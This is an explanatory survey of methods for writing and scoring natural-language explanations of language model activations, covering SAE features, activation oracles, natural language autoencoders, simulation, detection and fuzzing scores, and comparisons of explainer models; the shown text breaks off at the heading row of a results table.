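# Evaluating natural-language explanations of language model activations

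## What is an activation explanation, and which models take part in making one?

An activation explanation is a short text, usually in English, that describes what some of the numbers inside a language model represent. A language model predicts how a text continues. To do this, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, that tell a human reader almost nothing. Since 2023, researchers have been using language models to write descriptions of these numbers. They hope to learn things that a model's output does not show, such as that it selected a rhyme a full line in advance. This work is part of interpretability, the area of AI research that studies what happens inside neural networks.

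### Activations, neurons and features

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, typically of several thousand numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer adds something to the vector and hands on the sum, and researchers call this running sum the *residual stream*. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the step at layer $\ell$ like this, leaving out a normalisation step:

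$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

The attention term moves information between token positions, so the vector for one word can contain information from much earlier text. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) term transforms the vector at each position separately. The *activation* of a token at layer $\ell$ is the vector $h_\ell$ at that token's position, and the *target model* is the model that computed it.

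Single numbers are the obvious thing to explain first. Inside each MLP, the vector expands into a longer list, and each entry in that list is a *neuron*, with one value per token. If a neuron had a high value on the word "blue" and stayed near zero everywhere else, a one-word explanation would be enough. But many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond strongly to several concepts with no visible connection, so no short explanation fits them. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) summarises the usual account, which is that a model has more concepts to represent than it has dimensions, so the concepts overlap and each neuron helps represent many of them.

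A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is an attempt to pull the concepts apart again. It is a second, much simpler network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

$$h \approx b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Each $d_i$ is a direction in the dictionary, $f_i$ is how active that direction is on the current token, and $b$ is a constant vector. Nearly all the $f_i$ are zero. One of the SAEs in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) has 131,000 directions for Google's Gemma 2 9B, and fewer than 60 of them were active at once. SAE training rewards an accurate sum with few active terms, but not directions that a person can understand, so somebody has to work out afterwards what each one responds to.

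A *feature* is either a neuron or an SAE direction, whichever one an explanation describes. (Barez and colleagues ask more of the word: changing a feature should also change what the model does.)

### Explanations written from passages

In the first family of methods, the explainer works from example texts and is never given a vector. OpenAI researchers introduced this approach in 2023, and *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) summarizes it. The OpenAI researchers ran GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 50,000 texts. For each neuron, they took the 20 texts that activated it most and had GPT-4 write a short description of what the neuron responds to.

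Paulo and colleagues did the same for SAE features at a much larger scale. Their explainer, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, received 40 passages of 32 tokens each, with the active tokens marked and their strengths listed. One feature was active on phrases such as "will return to about its", "want to quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat". The explainer described it as prepositions and verbs of directional movement, often a return or a reversal. Another language model, the *scorer*, then received this description and had to identify which passages in a mixed set activate the feature. Simulation, detection and fuzzing are all versions of this test.

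This kind of explanation is a label that describes one feature in the dictionary across many texts. To read a whole activation, a researcher still has to look up several dozen labels and make sense of them together. The label also depends on the feature having a recognisable pattern in its inputs. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Gemma that makes the model produce words about reputation, but the passages that activate it have no simple description.

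### Explanations written from the activation itself

In the second family, the explainer receives the vector. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) calls these methods "activation verbalisers".

The simplest version needs no training. Patchscopes, a 2024 method that Barez and colleagues describe, runs the target model on a prompt such as "cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; ?" and replaces the internal vector at the question mark with the activation of interest. The prompt pushes the model to repeat whatever is in that position, so its next word is a reading of the activation. These readings can be distorted because an ordinary model was not trained with foreign vectors in that position.

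*LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) instead fine-tunes an explainer model for the task, using activations paired with questions and answers. The researchers know the answers because they put the relevant fact into the prompt. In one example that Barez and colleagues reproduce, the prompt instructs the target model to evoke "a brief sense of triumphant hubris" in its next reply. The explainer gets the activation and a question about how the assistant crafts its responses, and learns to answer that the responses show self-assured victory.

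Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, widened the training and gave the approach the name it now usually goes by. An *activation oracle* is a model that answers a researcher's questions about an activation. Its prompt contains a layer number, one placeholder token per activation, and a question such as whether the sentiment is positive. After the oracle's second layer, the method adds each activation $v_i$ to the oracle's own vector $h_i$ at the matching placeholder, scaled to the same length:

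$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i \rVert \, \frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert}$$

The training data, about a million examples, combine Pan and colleagues' questions about system prompts, seven yes/no classification tasks, and a task in which the oracle predicts the tokens just before or after those whose activations it is given. Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracles on a task unlike any of these. Other researchers had fine-tuned copies of Gemma 2 9B to play *Taboo*, giving hints about a secret word ("tree" in the paper's example) without ever writing it. Given activations from such a model and asked directly for the word, the oracle was right 21% of the time across 20 models, against 4% for the best earlier method that uses the model's internals.

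All of this supervision requires activations with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic introduced *natural language autoencoders* (NLAs) in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. NLAs don't need known answers in their main phase of training. An NLA consists of two models, an *activation verbalizer* (AV) and an *activation reconstructor* (AR). The AV receives an activation and writes four or five snippets of text about it, and the AR tries to reconstruct the activation from that text alone. Training rewards the AV when the reconstruction is close to the original. The usual measure of closeness is the fraction of variance explained (FVE).

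Their introductory example is a couplet. The activation is taken at the line break, after Claude Opus 4.6 has processed "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and before the text mentions a rabbit. The AV's explanation of that one activation describes a humorous verse that is probably about a rabbit, and Opus 4.6 goes on to end the couplet with "rabbit". The explanation also quotes a sentence about wearing a white jacket, which is not in the prompt.

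Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it an advantage that the AV was not asked about rabbits, because an oracle can build a plausible answer from the question itself. When they trained their own oracles, rewording a question raised or lowered the scores by up to ten percentage points.

### Which model does what

A single study can involve half a dozen models, and the word "model" in a summary of its results may refer to any of them.

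| Role | Task | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Target model | computes the activations | GPT-2 XL in OpenAI's neuron study |
| Explainer | writes the explanation | Llama 3.1 70B in Paulo and colleagues; the AV in an NLA |
| Scorer | predicts a feature's activity from the explanation | GPT-4 in OpenAI's neuron study |
| Reconstructor (AR) | turns an explanation back into an activation | a shortened copy of Opus 4.6 in Fraser-Taliente and colleagues |
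| Author of warm-start summaries | writes the texts on which the AV and AR first train | Claude Opus 4.5 in Fraser-Taliente and colleagues |
| Judge | grades an explanation, or answers questions from it | Claude Haiku 4.5 in Fraser-Taliente and colleagues |

An untrained AV produces nonsense when it receives an activation, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warm-start it by fine-tuning it on summaries of the text that led up to each activation. Opus 4.5 wrote these summaries from the text alone. The researchers prompted it for the four or five features a language model would be "thinking about" at that point, so the AV starts out imitating Opus 4.5's guesses about another model. They acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

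In OpenAI's neuron study and in the NLA work, the company that ran the study used its own models for every role in the table. But Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, trained NLAs for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, Google's Gemma-3-12B and the Swiss model Apertus, and had DeepSeek V4.1 Flash answer questions from the explanations. They also ran the same evaluation on the NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. A result for Anthropic's Qwen NLA therefore depends on an Alibaba target, an explainer that Anthropic trained and a DeepSeek judge. A low score could mean that the activation holds little information, that the explainer misses information that is there, or that the judge fails to use what the explainer wrote.

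### What "quality" can mean

In an example from Lek and colleagues, the source text reads "Jonn Hart is a stage name his real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell". The NLA's explanation refers to a clause that gives somebody's real name, but it gives three wrong versions of the name (Kristopher Ellis, a last name of Scott Gellell, Tracy Ellzell).

An explanation should let a reader predict something from it. Someone with only this explanation could probably tell that the text is about a person's real name, but would get the name wrong. Lek and colleagues measure this by giving a judge the explanation, a question and some candidate answers, but not the source text. In the first family of methods, a scorer does a similar job by predicting a feature's activity.

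Lek and colleagues also check whether the explanation's claims about the text are true, using a judge that does see the source. The judge splits the explanation into separate claims and marks each one as supported, contradicted or unsupported. It marks the invented names as contradicted. A claim that the text contradicts or does not support is a *confabulation*.

A third judge assesses readability, which is separate from whether the explanation is true. This judge is given only the explanation, and it marks the conflicting accounts of the name as a defect in coherence.

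None of these judges, though, measures whether the explanation describes what the activation encodes, which is what most people want to know. Lek and colleagues note that their check against the source does not assess how well an explanation describes the model's internal computation. The same explanation could arise in two ways. The activation may have encoded only that an unusual name was due, and the AV read this correctly and made up the rest. Or the activation may have encoded "Grizzell" and the AV failed to read it.

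The vocabulary in this area is unsettled, and papers use "faithful" in different ways. For Šekrst and Geld, a faithful explanation accurately describes what the activation does. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) applies the term only to individual claims and explicitly excludes whether an explanation describes the model's downstream computation.

### Why there is usually no answer key

Nobody designs a model's activations. They result from parameters set by training, and they come without a description of what the numbers mean. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a post for general readers, says the company scores explanations by reconstruction because it does not know what an activation encodes and so cannot check an explanation directly.

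The source text is a poor substitute. The model may have dropped a detail of the text by the layer in question, and an explanation that mentions that detail would then be wrong about the activation even though it matches the text. The activation can also hold something that the text does not contain, as appears to happen in the rabbit example. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an explainer can work out the surrounding text from the activation and answer from that. The explainer would then appear to have read the model's state.

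To check explanations, researchers build cases where they know part of what the activation should contain, such as an instruction in the prompt or a secret word learned in fine-tuning. They still assume that the information is present at the chosen layer and token. On one set of classification questions, the score for explanations from the Opus 4.6 NLA rose only from 83% to 86% over training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues list three possible reasons for the small gain: the information is missing from the activation, the evaluation is noisy, or the information is hard to put into words.

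The word "encodes" is ambiguous. Barez and colleagues discuss this problem for probes, which are small classifiers that predict a property from an activation. A powerful enough probe can compute a property that the activation does not meaningfully represent, so its success shows only that the property can be computed from the activation. One check is to train the same probe on random labels and see how much of its accuracy remains. An explainer with billions of parameters has far more capacity than a probe to compute such properties itself. Even if the activation does represent a property, later layers may not use it.

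Intervention experiments come closer to testing whether the model uses the information an explanation describes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "carrots" to "cheese" throughout the explanation of the line break, ran both versions through the AR, and added the difference between the two vectors to the target's activation. When the added vector was large enough, Opus 4.6 stopped rhyming on "rabbit", and about half the time it produced the new rhyme. This is decent evidence that the explanation captured something connected to the plan, but it doesn't confirm the rest of the wording. In a similar experiment, the researchers edited an explanation so that even numbers were penalized instead of rewarded, and the model switched towards odd ones. They interpret this as a change in the model's belief. Šekrst and Geld reply that the same intervention would have the same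 effect on a representation of the task instructions, or on a disposition towards certain outputs.

English may also lack words for what an activation represents. Barez and colleagues allow that a network may consistently use concepts that have no natural human description. Even a perfect explainer could describe an activation built from such concepts only approximately.

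## How is an explanation of a feature scored by prediction?

Researchers can check an explanation of a single feature more directly than an explanation of a whole activation, because running the target model gives the feature's true value on every token of any text. They can then compare the scorer's predictions with those values.

### Simulation

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), OpenAI's study of GPT-2 XL, introduced *simulation scoring*. The scorer, GPT-4, receives an explanation of a neuron and some text, and predicts how active the neuron is on each token, on a scale from 0 to 10. Each prediction is an average of the possible answers, weighted by the probability the scorer gives each one, so it can be a fraction. For example, a 10% chance of 0, a 70% chance of 1 and a 20% chance of 2 give a prediction of 1.1.

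The simulation score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted and the true activations:

$$\rho = \frac{\sum_{s,t}(a_{st}-\bar a)(\hat a_{st}-\bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_{s,t}(a_{st}-\bar a)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{s,t}(\hat a_{st}-\bar{\hat a})^2}}$$

Here $a_{st}$ is the true activation on token $t$ of text $s$, $\hat a_{st}$ is the predicted activation, and bars denote means over all tokens of all texts. The score is 1 for a perfect simulation and about 0 for predictions unrelated to the true activations.

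Take a feature with the explanation "words about returning or reversing" and a text of five tokens, with invented numbers:

| | They | wanted | to | circle | back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True activation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Prediction | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| True, minus its mean of 2 | −2 | −2 | −2 | 2 | 4 |
| Prediction, minus its mean of 2 | −2 | −1 | −2 | 0 | 5 |
| Product of the last two rows | 4 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 20 |

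The products add up to 30. The squared deviations add up to 32 for the true values and 34 for the predictions, so the score is $30/\sqrt{32 \times 34} \approx 0.91$. If the explanation had been "verbs of desire", the scorer might have predicted 10 on "wanted" and 0 elsewhere, for a score of about −0.40. Multiplying every prediction by ten wouldn't change either score, because correlation doesn't depend on scale.

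The formula pools the tokens of all texts, so a scorer can score above zero by telling texts apart, even if it locates nothing within them. For example, if we add a second five-token text on which the feature is inactive, a scorer that predicts 1 for every token of the first text and 0 for every token of the second gets 0.49. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) proves that any prediction that is constant within each text scores at most $\eta$, where $\eta^2$ is the share of the variance in the true activations that lies between texts. In the example, $\eta^2$ is 10/42. An explanation that names only the right topic can therefore get a respectable score if the test texts differ enough from each other.

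Bills and colleagues used texts that differ a lot because neurons are rarely active, so a random sample contains few activations to predict. Their "top-and-random" scoring, as Atkinson and Feucht describe it, mixes the texts that activate the neuron most with random ones. Scores on random text alone were quite low and fell in deeper layers, while top-and-random scores looked better. Even so, most explanations scored poorly. In a shorter post with the same title as the paper, OpenAI counted just over 1,000 explanations with a score of at least 0.8, out of 307,200 neurons, and called most of those neurons "not very interesting".

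An explanation could also get a high correlation because it works for GPT-4 in a way that a person cannot follow. Bills and colleagues checked for this and found that people preferred higher-scoring explanations.

They also compared the correlation with a more demanding test, *ablation scoring*, which replaces the neuron's real activations with the predicted ones while GPT-2 runs:

$$1-\frac{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{JSD}\big(m(x,\,n{=}s(x))\,\|\,m(x)\big)\big]}{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{JSD}\big(m(x,\,n{=}\mu)\,\|\,m(x)\big)\big]}$$

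In this formula, $m(x)$ is GPT-2's next-token probabilities on text $x$, $s(x)$ is the predicted activations of neuron $n$, and $\mu$ is the neuron's mean activation. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The score is 1 if swapping in the predicted activations leaves GPT-2's output unchanged, and 0 if the predictions do no better than the constant $\mu$. Because this test takes a lot of compute, Bills and colleagues mostly used correlation, which they considered a reasonable proxy.

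*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tests GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2 neurons in two ways. The first test takes each explanation literally, as a claim that the neuron is active on all and only the strings that refer to some concept. The second treats it as a claim that the neuron has a causal role in how GPT-2 handles that concept. Even the explanations GPT-4 was most confident in had high error rates and "little to no causal efficacy". Correlation may still rank explanations much as ablation does, even if the best of them explain little of the model's behaviour.

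An SAE allows an even stricter test. EleutherAI's *generating text using nl to simulate activations* describes replacing the SAE's encoder with a language model that simulates activations from the explanations, then putting those activations back into the target model. If the explanations and the SAE were perfect, the target model would behave as before. In *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) describe the results of their earlier attempt at this as mostly negative.

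### Detection and fuzzing

An explanation can fail by being too broad or too narrow. EleutherAI, the research group that developed detection and fuzzing, illustrated this in 2024 with a feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word *stop*" has high *recall*, meaning that it covers nearly all the cases where the feature is active, but low *precision*, because it also covers many cases where the feature is inactive. "*Stop* after *don't*" has high precision but low recall, because it misses the cases after "won't". Simulation favours the broad explanation, because a scorer that marks every "stop" can still reach a high correlation, particularly when most of the test texts activate the feature.

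Paulo and colleagues proposed treating an explanation as a yes/no classifier of whether a feature is active. They argued that this captures most of what there is to predict, because SAE features are zero almost everywhere.

In *detection*, the scorer receives the explanation and five shuffled passages of 32 tokens each. It answers 1 for a passage if the feature should be active anywhere in it, and 0 otherwise. One example in the prompt has the explanation "Words related to American football positions, specifically the tight end position". The correct answer is 1 for a passage about the Patriots tight end Rob Gronkowski and 0 for one about the names of months in *The Lord of the Rings*.

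In *fuzzing*, the scorer sees passages with some tokens highlighted and judges whether those tokens fit the explanation. With the same football explanation, the answer is 1 if the highlight falls on "tight end". The answer is 0 for a passage about offensive line coaches with "about" and "men" highlighted, although the passage is about football.

Both tests use balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on active and inactive passages:

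$$\mathrm{BA} = \tfrac12\big(\Pr[\text{yes}\mid\text{active}] + \Pr[\text{no}\mid\text{inactive}]\big)$$

If the scorer outputs "yes" for 80 of 100 active passages and 30 of 100 inactive ones, its balanced accuracy is (0.80 + 0.70)/2 = 0.75. Averaging the two rates matters when the groups differ in size. EleutherAI's early detection tests had 50 active passages and 20 inactive ones per feature, so a scorer that always output "yes" would have been right 71% of the time, but its balanced accuracy would have been 0.5, the same as random guessing.

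Simulation uses more input tokens than detection and fuzzing because it needs a number for every token, while they need one digit per passage. For 100 passages, Paulo and colleagues counted about 17,000 input tokens for detection, 20,000 for fuzzing and 105,000 for the more efficient form of simulation. That form requires the scorer's probabilities at every position of the prompt, which the providers of the leading closed models did not offer. Simulating one token at a time instead takes nearly 500,000 input tokens.

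The same explanation can score well on fuzzing and poorly on detection or simulation. Paulo and colleagues describe a Gemma feature that is active on phrases like "is needed" in "This is needed because Magento". Its explanation, about verbs that link a subject to additional information, scored 0.90 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. The scorer recognised the right verbs when they were highlighted, but the explanation was too vague about context for the scorer to pick out the right passages. Another explanation, about URLs with query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation, because predicting which part of a URL activates the feature is much harder than telling a highlighted link from highlighted ordinary text.

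The URL case also shows that a fuzzing score depends heavily on the test's negatives, the examples the scorer should reject. EleutherAI's 2024 version of fuzzing took passages where the feature was active and highlighted the wrong tokens in some of them. The scorer, Llama 3 70B, "utterly" failed to spot these. Neuronpedia, a website where researchers publish features and their explanations, has a score called *eleuther_fuzz* that instead highlights random tokens in passages where the feature is inactive. This is a much easier test, because the topic of the passage can reveal the answer. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) uses "fuzzing" for another measure, the area under the curve (AUC) for token-level predictions within active passages. Fuzzing scores from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers built their negatives the same way.

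Random negatives also weaken detection. Most SAE features are active in less than 0.1% of the text, so randomly chosen inactive passages have almost nothing in common with the active ones. Few of them will contain the word "stop", so the broad explanation from EleutherAI's example would pass. Paulo and colleagues suggest taking negatives from passages that activate similar features, citing earlier work in which a significant fraction of explanations could not be used to distinguish such features.

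### Changing the scorer or the examples

A weak scorer may fail to apply a good explanation, and the explanation then gets the blame. Paulo and colleagues had three models score the same explanations. The median scores were:

| Scorer | Fuzzing | Detection | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.26 |

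Switching between the two strong scorers, which come from different companies, made little difference on fuzzing and detection and somewhat more on simulation, the hardest of the three tasks. Scorer size mattered more. On fuzzing, where chance is 0.5, going from the 70B to the 8B scorer removed almost a quarter of the margin above chance. The 8B row needs some caution, because the paper reports the same fuzzing and detection figures, down to the quartiles, for the 8B model as an *explainer*, so one of the two may be a copying error. EleutherAI had already found the same dependence on size, but also that scores from small and large scorers correlate, so a small scorer can still be useful for ranking explanations. All three models date from 2024, and a current scorer would probably change the absolute numbers again.

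An explanation's score depends on which examples the explainer sees and which ones the scorer is tested on. When Paulo and colleagues gave the explainer only the strongest activations, the median fuzzing score was 0.73, compared with 0.77 for examples from the whole activation range. Scores for individual features changed much more. For one Gemma feature, the strongest examples led to an explanation about buffers that separate or protect things, which scored 0.80. Examples from the whole range also included "buffs" and the television character Buffy, and the resulting explanation scored 0.95. But for another feature, the strongest examples led to a clear explanation about food and leftovers, which scored 0.89, while examples from the whole range led to a vague one about prepositions and articles, which scored 0.57.

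Testing only on the strongest activations would not reveal the problem with the buffer explanation. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), a study of vision networks, criticizes most existing evaluations for measuring only recall and ignoring both weaker activations and inputs that match the explanation without activating the neuron. It recommends correlation, the measure used in simulation, but the choice of inputs matters for correlation too. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) checks whether a metric's score drops when the explanation covers extra inputs that it shouldn't. Correlation fails this check on a sample of top-activating and random inputs, while the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, passes.

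*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* claims in its subtitle that "Pipeline Choices Dominate Autointerpretability Score Variance". If this holds generally, a difference between two published scores is more likely to come from pipeline choices than from the quality of the explanations.

### Agreement with human ratings

Paulo and colleagues asked people to rate explanations against individual passages on a four-point scale, from "not related to the text" to "describes the activation of the tokens". The ratings covered 81 features and 700 passages. The rank correlation with the average human rating was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. Fuzzing did at least as well as simulation, which it was meant to replace, and used a fraction of the compute. A correlation of 0.69 is high enough to separate good explanations from bad ones across many features, but the score for any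 single feature can still be quite wrong.

Two scores that take less compute correlated much less with the human ratings. Embedding scoring, which uses a small model to measure how similar the explanation is to active and inactive passages, had a correlation of 0.32. Surprisal scoring, which measures whether the explanation makes active passages easier to predict, had a correlation of 0.34.

### Is the score about the explanation or the feature?

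A low score may mean that the explainer did a poor job. It may also mean that the feature has no pattern to describe. Paulo and colleagues' own results show how large the second effect can be. In the comparison below, Llama 3.1 70B wrote and scored all the explanations, and only the features changed:

| Features | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| SAE directions in Llama 3.1 8B (262,000) | 0.81 | 0.83 |
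| SAE directions in Gemma 2 9B (131,000) | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| SAE directions in Gemma 2 9B (16,000) | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Neurons in Gemma 2 9B (32 most active per token) | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Neurons in Llama 3.1 8B (32 most active per token) | 0.55 | 0.53 |

Explanations assigned at random scored 0.51, and explanations of the Llama neurons scored barely higher. Every row used the same explainer, and the difference between the top and bottom rows is several times larger than the difference between a 70B and an 8B scorer. Bills and colleagues also got higher scores by changing what they explained. When they searched GPT-2 for directions that were easy to explain, the average top-and-random score in layer 10 rose from 0.147 for neurons to 0.718 for the new directions.

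Paulo and Belrose object to explanation-based scores for this reason, at least for judging an SAE. Such a score also depends on how many examples the explainer saw, how the prompt marked the active tokens and how long the explanation could be. They also reject the assumption that an interpretable feature must have a meaning that fits into a short phrase. They define a feature as interpretable if a person can tell active from inactive examples, even if no one can say what the active ones have in common.

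Their test, *intruder detection*, doesn't use an explanation. The evaluator sees five passages with highlighted tokens. Four of the passages activate the feature, and the evaluator has to find the one that doesn't. If the four mention 2,000 kg of steel, 10 tons of wheat and similar quantities, a passage about walking a dog stands out. Random guessing is right 20% of the time.

Paulo and Belrose did the task themselves for 105 features from SmolLM2, a model with 135 million parameters. They were right 64% of the time, and 78% of the time when the active passages came from the strongest tenth of activations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.83 with theirs across features, and the humans mostly did better than Claude. This suggests that Claude was not relying on patterns too obscure for people to see. But the human evaluators were the researchers who had designed the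 test, and the check on whether two people agree covered only 40 features, with three to five trials each. Llama 3.1 8B was again too weak for the task, with 27% accuracy.

A faster version, *example embedding*, uses a small fine-tuned model to check whether a new active passage is closer to other active passages than to inactive ones. Its correlation with human intruder detection was 0.78, compared with 0.42 without the fine-tuning.

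On the same features, ordinary fuzzing scores correlated with human intruder detection at 0.77, about as well as the language model's own intruder scores did (0.75). Detection scores correlated less well, at 0.48. Fuzzing and human intruder detection rank features similarly even though only fuzzing depends on a written explanation. So when one explainer describes many features, differences in fuzzing scores probably reflect mostly the features themselves.

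A variant of the intruder test raises a problem for yes/no scoring. All five passages activate the feature, but one does so at a different strength. If strength carried no meaning, the evaluator could only guess, and would be right 20% of the time. Llama 3.1 70B found a weakly activating passage among four strong ones 51% of the time, but found a strong one among four weak ones only around 13% of the time, which is worse than chance. So for many features, strong and weak activations come from recognisably different text. Detection and fuzzing ignore this difference, while in simulation the evaluator tries to predict activation strength.

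Intruder detection still uses only the text that activates a feature, so Gemma's "reputation" feature, whose pattern lies in the model's output, would presumably fail it. For such features, Paulo and colleagues developed *intervention scoring*. They amplify the feature while the target model writes, then measure how much the altered text raises the probability that a scorer assigns to the explanation. Features with low fuzzing scores did slightly better on this measure than features with high ones, so some features that look uninterpretable may just need a description of their effects.

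A method that leaves out the explanation also cannot show which of two explanations is better. To find out, researchers have to use detection, fuzzing or simulation. They have to compare explanations of the same features, with the same scorer and test passages, so that a difference in scores cannot come from some features being easier to interpret than others.

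## Which language models write better explanations of features?

Stronger language models usually write better explanations of features, but few studies change only the model. Most also change the prompt, the examples or the number of attempts, and any of these changes can raise the scores even without a stronger model.

### Larger models and human writers

In its 2023 study, OpenAI found that the average simulation score rose with the explainer's capabilities. Atkinson and Feucht describe the rise as slow. Even GPT-4 wrote worse explanations than the people OpenAI hired to do the same task. Scores also dropped sharply as the target model got bigger.

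OpenAI also raised the scores without changing the explainer. GPT-4 suggested possible counterexamples to its explanation, then revised the explanation after seeing how active the neuron was on them.

EleutherAI ran a cleaner comparison in July 2024. Open Llama models and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet explained 350 features from a GPT-2 SAE, and Llama 3 70B scored the explanations by detection and fuzzing. Better models got higher scores, and the open models did "somewhat worse" than Claude. Any bias in the scorer toward its own model's explanations would have favored Llama, so Claude's lead is probably real. The size of the lead is hard to determine because EleutherAI published the scores and error bars as plots.

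Paulo and colleagues later reported median fuzzing scores of 0.76 for a 70B Llama explainer and 0.70 for an 8B one, although the second figure may be a copying error. In the same paper, using examples from the whole activation range raised the median by 0.04, so better examples may help almost as much as an explainer nearly nine times larger.

EleutherAI's comparison also included explanations of 35 features by one of the researchers. EleutherAI concluded that human and model explanations are similar. But an average over 35 features has an error about three times as large as an average over 350, so the comparison could easily have missed a moderate difference. The researcher wasn't always trying to write explanations that would score well, either. EleutherAI also scored random explanations as a lower bound.

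EleutherAI tried giving the explainer the strength of each activation and the tokens that the feature makes more likely. It also tried chain-of-thought prompting, where the explainer writes out its reasoning first. None of these changes improved scores significantly, and the explainers tended to focus on irrelevant details and write vaguer explanations.

### Choosing the best of many attempts

In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (2024), Choi, Huang and colleagues at the research lab Transluce had a cheap model write many explanations of each neuron, kept the best one, and trained smaller explainer models on the explanations they kept. They studied Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has 458,752 MLP neurons, and explained each neuron's positive and negative activations separately.

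For each neuron, GPT-4o-mini received 10 to 20 of the strongest texts, with the active tokens highlighted. It wrote $k$ explanations, and the researchers varied the texts and the worked example in the prompt so that the attempts would differ. They then kept the explanation with the highest simulation score $r$:

$$h^* = \arg\max_{h_1,\dots,h_k} r(h_j)$$

They computed $r$ on 20 strongly activating texts and 5 random ones, none of which the explainer had seen.

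An explainer's attempts at the same neuron can score very differently. GPT-4o-mini wrote five explanations of one neuron, and four scored between 0.01 and 0.28, including "tokens with specific capitalized letters" and a guess about stability and reliability. The fifth listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab", "LAB" and "CAB", and scored 0.86. With only one attempt per neuron, researchers would probably have concluded that GPT-4o-mini couldn't explain this neuron.

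Scoring dozens of explanations per neuron with a large model would have been too slow, so Choi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B as a scorer. They then built the explainers in three steps:

1. GPT-4o-mini wrote 50 explanations for each of 2,000 neurons, and the researchers fine-tuned a copy of it on the best ones.
2. The fine-tuned copy wrote 25 explanations for every neuron in the target, and the best of these went into a public database.
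3. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the database's explanations of 8,000 neurons.

With the original GPT-4o-mini, the average score of the best of $k$ explanations followed a power law in $k$, rising quickly over the first few attempts and then levelling off. The original model would need about 150 attempts to match the score that the fine-tuned copy reached with 50. The 8B Llama explainer scored higher still, though by a much smaller margin.

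GPT-4o-mini is the only proprietary model in this comparison, and it was small even by 2024 standards. The results therefore show that an 8B model can beat the prompted model it indirectly learned from, but not how it would compare with the strongest models of the time. Most of the improvement also came originally from repeated sampling, since the fine-tuning data consisted of the best sampled attempts.

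The highest-scoring explanation may fit the test texts by luck. Choi and colleagues checked 100 neurons on new texts, and the scores differed by only 0.04 on average.

They used the same new texts to compare the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini with a human expert on 100 neurons. The expert was one of the researchers, chosen because their explanations scored higher than those of three others. The expert could see each explanation's score and try again. The scores were:

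| Scorer | Model's explanations | Expert's explanations | Neurons on which the model scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 0.61 | 0.55 | 75 of 100 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, prompted | 0.38 | 0.34 | 65 of 100 |

The second row, which uses the prompted scorer, matters because the fine-tuned scorer was trained on explanations much like the model's own. The model still outscored the expert with the prompted scorer, but by a smaller margin. However, the model had 25 attempts per neuron, while the expert averaged three. Changing the scorer also shifted both average scores by more than 0.2.

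Choi and colleagues also compared different prompts, keeping GPT-4o-mini as the explainer. Highlighting the active tokens worked better than OpenAI's original format, which lists every token with its activation. One worked example was better than several. Chain-of-thought prompting lowered the scores, which agrees with EleutherAI's result. Both chain-of-thought results come from 2024 models that weren't trained to reason at length, so they may not apply to newer ones.

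Even with OpenAI's format, their scores were well above the 0.151 average they cite from OpenAI's study. But OpenAI used a different target model and different texts, so the difference doesn't show that GPT-4o-mini is a better explainer than the original GPT-4.

### GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5

*SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared three general-purpose models' explanations of SAE features from Gemma 2 9B, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 8B. The explanations came from Neuronpedia, where GPT-4o-mini wrote the default ones. All the evaluations used GPT-5.4 mini for their model-based steps.

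Their main metric, generative accuracy, reverses the usual test. A language model reads the explanation and writes texts that should activate the feature, and the researchers run the target model on them to see whether they do. The input score measures how well an explanation captures the texts that activate the feature, and the output score measures how well it captures the feature's effect on what the target writes. The averages over all six layers (two per target model) were:

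| Explainer | Generative accuracy | Input score | Output score |
|---|---|---|---|
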